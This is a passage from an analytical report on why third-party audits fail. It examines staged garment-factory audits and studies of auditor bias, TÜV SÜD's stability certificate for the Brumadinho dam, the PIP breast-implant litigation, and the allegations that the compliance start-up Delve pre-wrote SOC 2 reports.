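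Audit interviews should expose some of this, so managers prepare for them too. Workers in Myanmar said that one factory handed out written answers and hid the sheets before the auditors arrived. At another, staff stood close enough to listen. A few workers said that managers had paid them between 10,000 and 30,000 kyat, or two to six days' minimum wage, for answering well. Workers may conceal violations against them even without bribes or threats, because many feared that if the factory failed the audit, it would lose orders and they would lose their jobs.

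Finally, a factory can control where the auditor goes. Transparentem cites journalists and academics who have found that factories wall off parts of their premises, and that consultants in India and China take auditors to a "show factory" instead of the one they came to inspect. Every observation in a report on a show factory could be accurate, but the buyer would learn nothing about the factory that made its clothes.

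### How many audits rest on false records

Sarosh Kuruvilla, a professor of industrial relations at Cornell University, has tried to measure the problem. He and his colleagues spent two years persuading clothing companies, suppliers and other groups to share their data, and signed non-disclosure agreements to get it. The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* reports that about 45% of 40,458 factory audits rested on falsified or unreliable information.

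The 45% figure mostly reflects audits in China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, or 78%. More than half of the audits in those two countries were unreliable. The other 8,806 audits took place in eleven other countries. (Transparentem counts twelve countries in the whole study, not thirteen.) If exactly 45% of all the audits were unreliable, at most about 27% of those in the eleven countries were.

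The summary does not explain how the researchers decided that an audit was unreliable, and the 45% depends heavily on their test. If they relied on auditors noticing problems in the records, they would have counted audits as reliable when forgeries fooled the auditors, and the true share would be higher. If they counted audits as unreliable because of careless record keeping, the figure would overstate deliberate fraud.

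Fraud probably explains at least part of the figure, because the unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones. Careless record-keeping should produce errors in both directions, whereas a manager who falsifies records wants the factory to look better. A clothing company that averages all its audit results will therefore probably overestimate how well its suppliers treat their workers.

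Smaller surveys cited by Transparentem also suggest that deception is common. In 2018, 40% of 203 auditors from 16 countries reported meeting workers who seemed to have been coached. The Fair Labor Association reported in 2010 that 40% of the suppliers it had audited that year presented fake wage records. In a 2016 survey at 18 garment factories in Myanmar, 20% of workers said someone had told them to hide children during inspections. These surveys counted different things, so the similarity of their percentages is partly a coincidence.

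### What nearly 17,000 audits show about auditors

Audit reports also differ for reasons other than deception. Short and colleagues obtained the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies for 2004 to 2009, and analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They counted the violations in each report, using only types that the company's auditors interpreted the same way everywhere, such as child labour, working hours, minimum wages, and health and safety. These types included blocked or locked exits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

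Comparing auditors by their averages would be misleading, since some auditors visit worse factories. The researchers therefore compared audits of the same factory. In simplified form, their model was

expected violations = exp(factory + year + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The factory term accounts for whatever stays constant about a factory, such as its industry. Each x is a feature of the audit, such as whether a team member had been to the factory before, and each b measures how much that feature raises or lowers the count. A coefficient of −0.04 multiplies the expected count by e^−0.04, or 0.96, which is 4% fewer violations.

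The comparison also assumes that the company did not choose auditors for a factory based on the result it expected. Its managers told the researchers that they assigned auditors based on language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor.

| Difference between audits of the same factory | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 2% more |
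| All-female team instead of all-male | 5–6% more |
| Mixed team instead of all-male | 7% more |
| Supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Visit was unannounced | about 3% more, not statistically significant |

Experience mattered more than any single factor in the table. Based on the rounded published coefficients, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record about 20% more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year. Each additional year added less, and the gain levelled off at roughly nine years. Teams trained in auditing skills, such as detecting payroll manipulation, also recorded more violations, but there was no evidence that teams with graduate degrees did.

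The reasons for these differences are less clear. Returning auditors may grow friendly with the managers, or may recheck the problems they found last time and miss new ones. Auditors told the researchers that factory workers are mostly women and talk more openly to other women, which might explain why all-male teams recorded less. The researchers could not test this because they had no data on the sex of each factory's workers.

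Most of the effects are modest. The model multiplies them, so a returning all-male team paid by the supplier would record about 17% fewer violations than an equally experienced and trained mixed team that is new to the factory and paid by the buyer. This gap is far too small to explain how a dangerous factory could pass, but it justifies choosing auditors more carefully, especially as the changes are inexpensive.

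### Who pays, and how busy the inspector is

The 8% difference for payment is the most relevant to certification, since members of a scheme usually pay for their own audits, but it is probably an imperfect measure of the effect there. In these records the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who should pay, so a supplier that paid could not usually choose a lenient auditor. The effect on the report could well be larger when a factory both pays for and chooses its auditor, because it has more influence.

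In *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, Palmarozzo (2023) compared four ways a global clothing brand obtained its auditors. The brand's own employees recorded more violations. This is consistent with auditors reporting more when they answer to the buyer, though employees may also know the brand's rules better.

Even an honest auditor with no financial interest can be inconsistent. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel studied thousands of food-safety inspections, including 5,328 that were an inspector's first of the day and 3,618 that were the second. They report that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance. The previous visit was to a different business, so it should not have affected the next inspection.

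Food safety inspectors also became more lenient as the day went on. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reports that they cited 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection, and 5.1% fewer when the visit risked making them finish late. By the third inspection of a day, they would cite about 6% fewer violations than in the first, a drop nearly as large as the effect of who pays in the factory audits. Labour audits often last longer than restaurant inspections, so the figures may not carry over. But a tired auditor with a plane to catch is under similar pressure, and a certification body can fix the problem by changing the timetable.

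### What violation counts cannot show

In all of these studies, the researchers counted recorded violations and did not know how many there really were. Suppose a factory has V violations and an auditor records a share d of them, so the report contains V × d. If two teams audit the same factory and V stays the same, the ratio of their counts shows which team has the higher d, but not how high either d is.

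For example, 6.5 recorded violations could be 90% of the violations at a factory with about 7, or 10% of those at a factory with 65. If the factory then pays for its own audit and the count falls by 8%, the share recorded falls to about 83% in the first case and about 9% in the second. The data would be the same in both cases, but a buyer could place some trust in the first audit and hardly any in the second.

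A higher count of violations isn't always more accurate. An inexperienced or overzealous auditor may write up things that are barely violations, and Short and colleagues point out that new government inspectors tend to cite every violation they find. Short and colleagues also count a locked exit the same as a missing first-aid kit, so their total would hardly change if auditors became better at finding the few violations that kill people.

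The records also show that, on average, a factory's second audit listed 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth listed 2.8 fewer. The factories may have corrected the problems that auditors found, or they may equally have learned what auditors look for and become better at hiding it. Both probably happened, but the counts cannot show in what proportion.

Short and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences between audits could have affected their results, and they recommend randomised experiments. A backcheck would add an estimate of V. The pollution audits in Gujarat, covered in a later section, had both a randomised experiment and backchecks.

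### Surprise visits, outside interviews and complaints

Auditors can try to counter staged evidence by arriving unannounced. Transparentem recommends doing so at night or at weekends, when forced overtime and illegal work by adolescents are most likely. Unannounced visits should make it harder to hide workers, but the violation counts show surprisingly little sign of this. In the Short study, unannounced visits recorded 0.2 more violations per audit than announced ones. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value of 0.15, is roughly −0.1 to 0.5, so a large average effect is unlikely in these data.

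Despite this result, there are two reasons not to give up on surprise visits. First, the hidden violations may be few but serious. A factory that locks a dozen 14-year-olds in a storeroom during an audit might avoid only one or two entries on the checklist. Second, a surprise visit cannot undo year-round preparations such as false payrolls, forged birth dates and standing instructions about what to tell visitors. An unannounced audit that relies on the same documents and interviews in the manager's presence will probably find much the same things as an announced one.

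Interviewing workers thoroughly looks more promising, though the evidence is thin. After one investigation, two sets of buyers audited the same site, which employed between 1,500 and 2,000 people. One company's auditors and a local organisation interviewed 135 workers in four hours and found no major issue that needed immediate correction. An ethical trade consultancy working for other companies interviewed 210 workers over two and a half days and found several major issues. Its individual interviews averaged 30 minutes. If the first team had interviewed workers one by one, four interviewers working without a break could have given each worker only about seven minutes. This is a single site, and the two teams also differed in ways other than time.

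Transparentem interviewed workers outside the factory, and they repeatedly made allegations that auditors did not confirm. In Myanmar, buyers later had every investigated factory audited, and the auditors found no current workers under 18, though one company conceded that a section of a factory had "probably" employed casual workers as young as 15 before its audit. In Malaysia, workers said that their employer had given them keys to passport lockers only to deceive auditors, since they could not use the keys freely. A local organisation assessed the factory for a buyer and found no evidence of deception, but several workers then told Transparentem that they still could not get their passports freely. The evidence does not show whether auditors missed violations, factories had corrected some of them, or some workers were mistaken. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on an audit with no interviews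 away from the factory.

Some audits involve no workers. In *Unraveling Organic and Ethical Cotton*, Transparentem reports that none of the workers on the cotton farms it investigated in India had ever spoken to an auditor. Better Cotton's auditor in Brazil also did not speak to the residents of Capão do Modesto.

A hotline lets workers choose when to speak and stays open after the auditors leave, but few people may use it. Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026), in *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, surveyed retail and food-service workers in the United States and found that 38% had experienced violations of labour standards. Of those workers, 26.5% complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported the violation to a state or federal agency. In a workforce of 1,000, that would mean 380 people with a violation, about 100 who complain and about five who tell an agency.

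Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. They did not study hotlines or clothing factories, but a migrant whose employer holds his passport probably has more to fear than an American shop worker. A buyer therefore shouldn't take a lack of hotline complaints as evidence that a factory is complying. Unions seem to help a great deal. Unionisation was associated with an eightfold increase in the rate of complaints to the government, although unionised workplaces may differ in other ways that also make it easier to complain.

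## The Brumadinho dam: a stability certificate signed despite doubts, and what certifiers owe victims

The labour auditors in Karachi may never have seen a locked exit, but the engineers who certified the stability of a dam at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, had calculated for themselves how narrow its safety margin was.

The dam collapsed at about 12:28 on 25 January 2019. It belonged to Vale, the world's biggest iron ore miner, and held tailings, the wet waste left from processing ore. A technical panel retained through Vale's lawyers estimated that about three quarters of the tailings escaped in less than five minutes, according to BTW Media. The mud killed 270 people. Some counts, such as the one in Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), give 272 because they include two unborn babies.

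Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company based in Munich, had declared the dam stable.

### What the factor of safety measures

The dam was 86 metres high and about 720 metres wide. Its owners had raised it in stages since 1976 by the upstream method, in which each new stage rests partly on tailings already in the reservoir. In their indictment, state prosecutors at the Ministério Público de Minas Gerais call this method cheaper but riskier. The main danger is liquefaction, in which loose, waterlogged tailings suddenly lose their strength and flow like a liquid.

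Engineers express the margin against a slide as a factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength available to resist sliding ÷ strength needed to prevent it

A slope with a factor of safety of 1 is on the point of sliding. The calculated factor depends on what the engineer assumes about water. A drained analysis assumes that water has time to escape from the tailings as the load changes, while an undrained analysis assumes that it does not, so pressure builds up and loose tailings weaken. The undrained figure is the relevant one for liquefaction.

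TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated an undrained factor of safety of 1.09 in 2018, according to World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019). A panel of international experts convened by Vale had recommended at least 1.3 the year before. At 1.09, the dam reaches its limit if the tailings lose about 8% of their strength (1 − 1/1.09), compared with about 23% at 1.3.

Engineers want a margin because they never know a dam's strength exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that the true factor of safety is normally distributed around the calculated one with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chance that the true factor is below 1 would then be about 18% if the calculated factor is 1.09, and about 0.1% if it is 1.3.

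The calculation at Brumadinho depended on readings of water pressure inside the dam. According to the audit summary, those readings were unreliable, all the instruments for detecting ground movement were installed incorrectly, and nobody had studied what might trigger liquefaction. Such poor data was a good reason to ask for more than the usual safety margin.

### How TÜV SÜD came to sign

Doubts about the dam's stability predated TÜV SÜD's contract. According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a 2016 study had produced unfavourable results, and experts disagreed about the right method. One method indicated an imminent risk of failure and the other a stable dam, and the dam kept its certificate. Vale hired TÜV SÜD's subsidiary in 2017. The subsidiary found that the factor of safety was below the internationally recognised minimum and found the same problem again in 2018, but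 it certified the dam in June and September of that year.

Investigators later seized emails and documents that, according to the BBC's *Brazil dam*, show that TÜV SÜD's staff had known about liquefaction at the dam for around a year and that their analyses did not reach the official level for certification. In a May 2018 email, which the Brazilian press published after the collapse, a TÜV SÜD engineer told colleagues that the dam looked likely to fail the liquefaction study. He wrote that, strictly speaking, they could not sign the declaration if it failed, but that Vale would put them against the wall and ask whether they were going to sign.

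Fox News (2019), relaying the BBC's findings, reported that TÜV SÜD changed its certification process after staff acknowledged that the dam was unlikely to pass. This change is central to the case against the company. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre goes further and calls the new calculation methods faulty.

Engineers may change a method for good reasons, such as getting better data or finding an error. The change is more suspicious when it follows a failing result and the client needs a pass. The new method does not fully explain the certification, because 1.09 is still well below the 1.3 that the panel had recommended. To certify the dam, the engineers also had to accept a lower threshold.

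TÜV SÜD told its client about some of the dam's problems. Its August 2018 audit report included pictures of cracks in drainage channels and recommended a new monitoring system that could detect tiny movements, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal (2019). The engineers also stated that the dam met the minimum legal requirements for stability. A careful reader of the full report could have worked out that the safety margin was thin.

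The stability declaration recorded only whether the dam was stable, so a miner eating lunch below it had no reason to know that its factor of safety was 1.09. Mining Technology reported that, after the collapse, Vale said the dam had all its safety and stability certificates from local and foreign specialists, and that the company had carried out all 17 improvements TÜV SÜD had suggested.

The case met at least two of the four conditions for a breach to reach an audit report, since the dam's stability was within scope and the auditor had the evidence. So either the engineers judged 1.09 to be good enough, which would be an error of judgement, or they thought it wasn't and signed anyway, which would be false reporting. The signature looks the same in both cases, and much of the litigation is about which happened.

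### Pressure from the client

Mine owners had to file a stability declaration with Brazil's mining agency twice a year, and a dam without one had to stop operating. Vale therefore needed a signature by a fixed date, and every engineer involved would have known the consequences for their client if they refused to sign.

TÜV SÜD also had more to lose than the fee for one audit. The BBC valued the firm's contracts with Vale at and around the site at €4 million. One of them, from December 2017, was to assess liquefaction at this dam and suggest solutions, and one of those solutions failed in June 2018. TÜV SÜD was both advising Vale on a hazard and certifying that the hazard was under control. Accredia's guidance for certifiers of management systems, described in the first section, forbids a similar combination. The guidance did not apply to dams, but the reason behind it does. An auditor who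 refuses the certificate may be admitting that his own firm's advice hasn't worked.

Prosecutors say that other certifiers had already pointed to risks at the dam, and allege that Vale replaced one of them, Tractebel, after a disagreement over the factor of safety. If so, this was an unusually direct form of auditor shopping, and TÜV SÜD's engineers had a recent example of what could happen to an auditor who said no. The state prosecutors' indictment has one chapter on "pressure, collusion, rewards and conflict of interest" between the two companies, and another on how Vale allegedly rewarded and punished its outside auditors. The defendants contest these accusations.

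There is some direct evidence that the engineers were thinking about money. Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that the claimants in the Munich case rely on internal messages from May 2018 in which staff worried about losing Vale's contracts if TÜV SÜD refused to certify. One engineer also told Brazilian police that a Vale manager had asked him whether TÜV SÜD would sign, and that he took the question as pressure, with the contract at stake. The engineer and the manager are both now defendants, so each has an interest in how the conversation is remembered.

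The messages strongly suggest that commercial pressure played a part, but they do not prove that it was decisive. The engineers may have persuaded themselves that the new method was sound, or that the repairs they recommended would come in time. Nobody at TÜV SÜD had any reason to want a collapse, and €4 million is a small sum for a group with annual revenue of more than €2 billion, though it was probably a large one for the Brazilian office. The section on pollution audits in Gujarat covers what an auditor gains and loses by reporting accurately. From the incomplete public record, I think pressure made a doubtful judgement easier to reach, but a court with all the emails may reach a harsher or milder conclusion.

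### TÜV SÜD's defence

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It told TNOnline (*Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*) that the declarations were legitimate and complied with the law and technical standards, and that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued them. It also says that the authorities inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problem. The German parent company says that it was not involved in the declarations and that qualified engineers in Brazil prepared them.

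The people below the dam needed to know whether it had an adequate safety margin for the months until the next declaration. TÜV SÜD (2019) described the declaration as an account of the dam's condition when Vale received it. The similar claim that the dam was stable at the time is true in one sense, since it stood for another four months, but people could see that it was standing without an engineer's certificate.

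How much the November inspection helps TÜV SÜD depends on what the inspectors did. An inspector walking along a dam can see cracks and leaks but not the dam's undrained strength. If the inspectors took the factor of safety from TÜV SÜD's own work, their clearance adds very little to it.

The argument about legal compliance is stronger. If Brazilian rules at the time allowed engineers to accept an undrained factor of 1.09, TÜV SÜD applied a poor standard correctly, and the fault lies at least partly with the standard. The claimants say TÜV SÜD checked the dam against lower standards than Brazilian law and international norms required. The Munich court plans to have a professor of geotechnics assess whether 1.09 was sufficient.

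TÜV SÜD also argues that nobody has conclusively established a causal link between its certificate and the collapse. Technical explanations of the collapse do differ. The panel retained through Vale's lawyers attributed it to slow internal deformation of the tailings and heavy rain, in a dam that had been only marginally stable for most of its life (summarised in World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*). Brazil's Federal Police concluded that the decisive cause was drilling into the dam with injected water.

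The theory that drilling triggered the collapse does not obviously help TÜV SÜD. Brasil de Fato reports that, according to documents in the police inquiry, TÜV SÜD was the intermediary between Vale and the drilling contractor, Fugro. Another contractor had declined the job because the plan left out equipment it considered necessary, and had emailed international recommendations to a TÜV SÜD engineer to explain why. Even if drilling was the trigger, a thin safety margin could also be a cause, because drilling that would not harm a dam with a comfortable margin may bring down one that is close to its limit.

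### The cases in Brazil, Germany and England

Nearly eight years after the collapse, no criminal court has decided whether anyone at TÜV SÜD committed a crime, and no German court has decided whether the company owes the victims anything. So far, courts have mostly ruled on whether the cases may continue.

| Place | Proceeding | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Criminal case against 16 people, Vale and TÜV SÜD's subsidiary | Courts hearing witnesses, no verdict |
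| Munich | Civil claim against TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million | Court hearing engineers, ruling expected in 2027 |
| Munich | Criminal investigation of a German TÜV SÜD manager | No charge |
| England | Civil claim over a different dam, against BHP | TÜV SÜD is not a defendant |

In Brazil, five of the 16 individual defendants worked for TÜV SÜD. All 16 face 270 counts of aggravated homicide because prosecutors allege that they knowingly accepted the risk of deaths, while Vale and TÜV SÜD face only environmental charges. In March 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously refused to end the case against three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale (*Justiça rejeita habeas corpus e mantém ação penal contra 4 réus*, 2026). The engineers then told the Superior Court of Justice that prosecutors had charged them over liquefaction with no defined trigger, and that the police finding about drilling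 had turned this into a different case.

That court also refused on 16 June. The reporting judge held that prolonged omissions and a possible trigger were complementary explanations, and that the technical disagreement should be settled at trial, according to Gazeta's *STJ mantém ações contra funcionários por rompimento da barragem em Brumadinho*. The court found the charges coherent enough to try but did not rule on whether they are true. The defendants should begin giving evidence in March 2027, and the judge may then send them before a jury.

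A Brazilian court has also barred TÜV SÜD from issuing new reports in the country. Vale has so far paid far more than TÜV SÜD. In 2021 Vale agreed a settlement of 37.7 billion reais with the state of Minas Gerais and other public authorities, and TÜV SÜD was not a party to it.

The civil case in Munich is the main test of whether a certifier must compensate third parties. The claimants are two municipalities and 1,456 survivors and relatives. They argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to sign, the authorities would have evacuated people and restricted work at the mine. The court follows German procedure but applies Brazilian law because the harm occurred in Brazil. In May 2026 it spent three days questioning an expert on what that law requires. Brazilian environmental law can make even an indirect polluter pay without proof of fault. The court still has to decide whether this rule covers a certifier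 or its foreign parent.

The link to the parent company depends on a meeting of a few people in May 2018. The claimants' lawyer says worried Brazilian staff showed a German engineer a presentation on the dam's stability, and that the decision to certify followed. The first engineer to testify in December 2026 said he had not discussed technical questions with his German colleague (Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*). But he also said staff regarded the German as a kind of superior, according to a news agency report of the same hearing (2026). This testimony could support either side, since the German may have had authority over the decision without understanding the engineering.

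Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide. ECCHR, which supported the original complaint, warns that the time limit expires in January 2029 (*Brumadinho-Dammbruch*). German media have reported that investigators first went to TÜV SÜD's headquarters for evidence in 2024. The prosecutors blame the delay on the size of the case and the difficulty of obtaining and translating Brazilian documents (*Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências*, 2026).

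The English litigation concerns a different dam, the Fundão dam near Mariana, which failed in 2015. It is easy to confuse with these cases, partly because the law firm Pogust Goodhead represents victims in both. In November 2025 the English court ruled for the victims against the mining company BHP, but it did not consider TÜV SÜD's work at Brumadinho.

### The PIP breast implants and TÜV Rheinland

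European courts have already ruled on a certifier's duty to people who never hired it, in a case about breast implants. The certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a separate company from TÜV SÜD.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. By the time French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. PIP's founder admitted that his staff had hidden the unapproved material from TÜV Rheinland's auditors, and a French criminal court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

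TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, the outside firm that EU law requires to assess makers of higher-risk medical devices before they can sell their products. It examined the implants' design documents and audited PIP's quality system. Between 1998 and 2008 it made eight visits to the factory, all announced. It did not test implants or look at the business records, where purchases of the approved gel would have been too small for the number of implants PIP was selling.

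Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had PIP implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a notified body. The EU court answered in February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15).

The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the notified body must take every step needed to meet its obligations, including deciding whether to restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients as well as to serve manufacturers. It left it to national law to decide when a patient can claim damages.

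The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because nothing showed that TÜV Rheinland had received evidence of a problem and ignored it. In another PIP case, in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the dispute back to a lower court to examine the facts.

In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 for failing in its duties of checking and vigilance. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained throughout that it was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. Both countries were applying the same EU directive, so a certifier's liability can depend heavily on what a national court thinks the certifier should have noticed.

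The EU closed part of the gap with unannounced audits. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry them out at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made them compulsory but set the minimum at one every five years. It also requires auditors to test a sample of devices and compare it with the approved design. A manufacturer can still cheat between visits, but it can no longer count on several weeks' warning before every audit, as PIP could.

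### When the auditor already knows

*Schmitt* is binding only on the old rules for medical devices, and the Munich court will decide the Brumadinho case under Brazilian law. Its reasoning is still useful for other audits because it separates a duty to search for problems from a duty to act on them. TÜV Rheinland argued that it had not known of the problem, but TÜV SÜD cannot argue this about the dam's factor of safety, because its own engineers had calculated it.

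The threshold in *Schmitt* is also fairly low, since it requires only evidence that a device *may* not comply. A court judgment or a well-documented investigation would normally meet it. An auditor who received one would not have to withdraw the certificate at once, but could no longer rely on routine checks. He would have to use whatever methods could settle the question, including surprise visits, product tests or the client's accounts if necessary. Replying that the complaint lacked objective evidence, as Peterson did about aerial spraying in Brazil, would not meet this standard.

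If auditors must act on evidence but have no duty to look for it, they may be safest looking as little as possible. An auditor who doesn't open the accounts, for example, won't find the missing gel. Compulsory unannounced visits and product tests reduce this problem because auditors can't choose to skip them. Courts can also reduce it by asking what a competent auditor would have found, as well as what the auditor in the case knew.

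Victims of a false clearance in a voluntary scheme would probably find it harder to win in court. The law required a notified body's certificate before PIP could sell its implants, and a stability declaration before Vale could operate its dam, so the claimants can argue that a refusal would have prevented the harm. A clothing factory can often keep working without an SA8000 certificate, and a farm can sell its cotton without a Better Cotton licence. The families in Karachi or at Capão do Modesto would have to show that the auditor owed them a duty and that somebody would have acted if the auditor had refused clearance.

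## Delve: security reports alleged to have been written before the audit

SOC 2 reports are also voluntary, but many software companies cannot sell to large businesses without one. In the United States, suppliers usually use the report to show that they protect their customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain these reports, of writing the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. Delve denies this.

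### What a SOC 2 report covers

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which date from 2011. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses the controls that a service company, such as a cloud provider, uses to protect its customers' data. A control is a specific safeguard, for instance cancelling an employee's passwords on the day they leave. The examination can cover some or all of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so two SOC 2 reports may have little in common.

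Under state law, only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign a SOC 2 report, according to Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026). She says the level of assurance is comparable to that of an audit of company accounts. She also stresses that the report is a CPA's opinion on one company's controls, not a certification.

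In a Type 1 report, the CPA gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the CPA also tests whether they worked over a period of months. Buyers usually prefer a Type 2 because a company can write a good policy just before a Type 1 and ignore it afterwards. Jeff Brown points out in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that even a Type 2 does not guarantee security, since it covers only particular controls for a limited time.

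The company and the auditor write different parts of the report. The company describes its systems, signs a statement that the description is accurate, and supplies the list of controls. The auditor must design the tests, record the results and write the opinion. The dispute about Delve is mostly over who wrote the auditor's parts.

### The leaked drafts

Delve, founded in 2023, sells companies a platform for collecting audit evidence and introduces them to auditors. It raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. In December 2025 an anonymous sender emailed a few hundred of its customers to say that a publicly accessible spreadsheet contained links to their draft reports. Some of them compared notes and published their findings in March 2026 under the name DeepDelver, with the title *Delve*.

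The leak included 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2. DeepDelver searched them for sentences from what looked like a standard text and found one about endpoint security in 493 of them. The widely repeated claim that 493 reports were nearly identical comes from this search, which shows that the reports shared sentences but does not measure how similar the whole reports were. The sentences came from the system description, which the company is supposed to write, and a company can use template wording and still do what it describes.

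The auditor's parts are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports had the same tests, the same results and even the same missing word. In every one, the auditor supposedly could not test four controls because nothing had triggered them. For example, no company had significantly changed its staff or their roles, and none had lost a customer.

Suppose each company had a 95% chance of getting through its three months without a significant staff change, which is a generous estimate for start-ups. If the companies were independent, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95^259, or about one in 590,000. Even at 99% each, it would be only about 7%. Some of the leaked files were tests with company names like "sdf", so there were fewer than 259 real companies, but probably not few enough to change the conclusion.

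One of the four results did not match its control, which was having cybersecurity insurance. An auditor can test that by asking to see the policy, but the drafts stated that no test was possible because there had been no cyber incidents.

Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusion before the customer had supplied a description of its company, a network diagram or a signature. An auditor could still have rewritten such a draft after doing real tests. DeepDelver therefore compared drafts with final reports and says the text was the same, apart from the auditor's digital signature. This comparison is the most important check in the article, but the article illustrates it with only two companies, Ziina and Cluely.

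### Evidence from templates, and the firms that signed

DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied the evidence. The platform offered ready-made board minutes, ten default risks and three imaginary security incidents, which customers could accept with a few clicks. One member's company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never took place. Delve allegedly marked training, background checks and laptop security as complete for employees who had done none of them. If true, marking these tasks as complete is much more serious than offering a template, because the customer had no part in it.

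The company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, and kept quiet when the platform gave a potential buyer untrue answers about its security. People rarely invent such embarrassing details about themselves, though anonymity makes them easier to admit.

According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers in the preceding six months used one of two auditing firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It alleges that both operated from India behind American mailing addresses and signed reports without testing anything. The location is weak evidence, since accountants in India can test controls as well as those in America. Whether the person signing held an American licence matters far more. DeepDelver infers the lack of testing from the identical text. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, because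 auditors should record their tests there.

One leaked draft had the cover of a third firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number. Lovable, an AI start-up, had a report from a fourth firm, Prescient, and the tests and conclusions in it did seem specific to Lovable. But DeepDelver found that this report also contained Delve's standard description, which included security measures that Prescient had not tested.

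### Delve's answers

Delve replied in *Response to Misleading Claims* and later in a statement by its founders, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* (Kaushik).

| Allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|
| Delve writes the audit reports | It gives customers a draft to edit. Licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report |
| The auditors are certification mills | Customers can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also use |
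| The reports are copies | Overlap is normal because companies follow the same standards, and the templates come from auditors |
| Delve fabricates evidence | Minutes, policies and forms are starting points that customers must review and change |
| Only 14 integrations with other software are real | The platform supports more than 120 automated integrations |
| Delve passed off another company's tool as its own | It built on open-source code whose licence permits commercial use, and substantially rebuilt it |

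Kaushik, the chief executive, also alleges that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences, stole internal data and used it in a smear campaign. He says the posts mix fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. But he concedes that in growing quickly Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to".

Delve says the customer receives a draft before the auditor tests the controls. That would be harmless if the draft left the results blank. The defence that overlap is normal is convincing for the system description and the list of controls, but not for results about what happened at a particular company. Neither statement addresses the allegation about employees who had done none of the checks.

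The alleged cyberattack is a reason to question the group's motives, but it would not make the drafts false. If anything, the accusation supports their authenticity, because Kaushik calls the stolen file Delve's own audit tracking spreadsheet. In December, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces, he had blamed human error for making the document public, and both explanations could be true.

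### What has happened since

The best-supported claims are those Delve accepts, which are that the spreadsheet was real, that customers received draft reports, and that the platform offered pre-filled documents. IANS repeated DeepDelver's counts without describing a new analysis of the files. None of this is a finding by a regulator or court that anyone committed fraud.

Delve says it has halted any automation that interacts with audits and removed auditing firms that do not meet its standards, though it has not named them. An innocent company under this much pressure might do the same. Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced that they were moving to rival platforms, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes a post by Delve's chief operating officer saying that Delve and Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it,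 had "parted ways".

Delve has also offered customers a free second audit by an independent firm. This could work as a backcheck, but it would be more convincing if customers found their own auditor instead of being introduced to one by Delve. A second audit might well find that some customers have good security. Scape, a customer, maintained in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. If so, its report might be worthless as evidence without being a false clearance.

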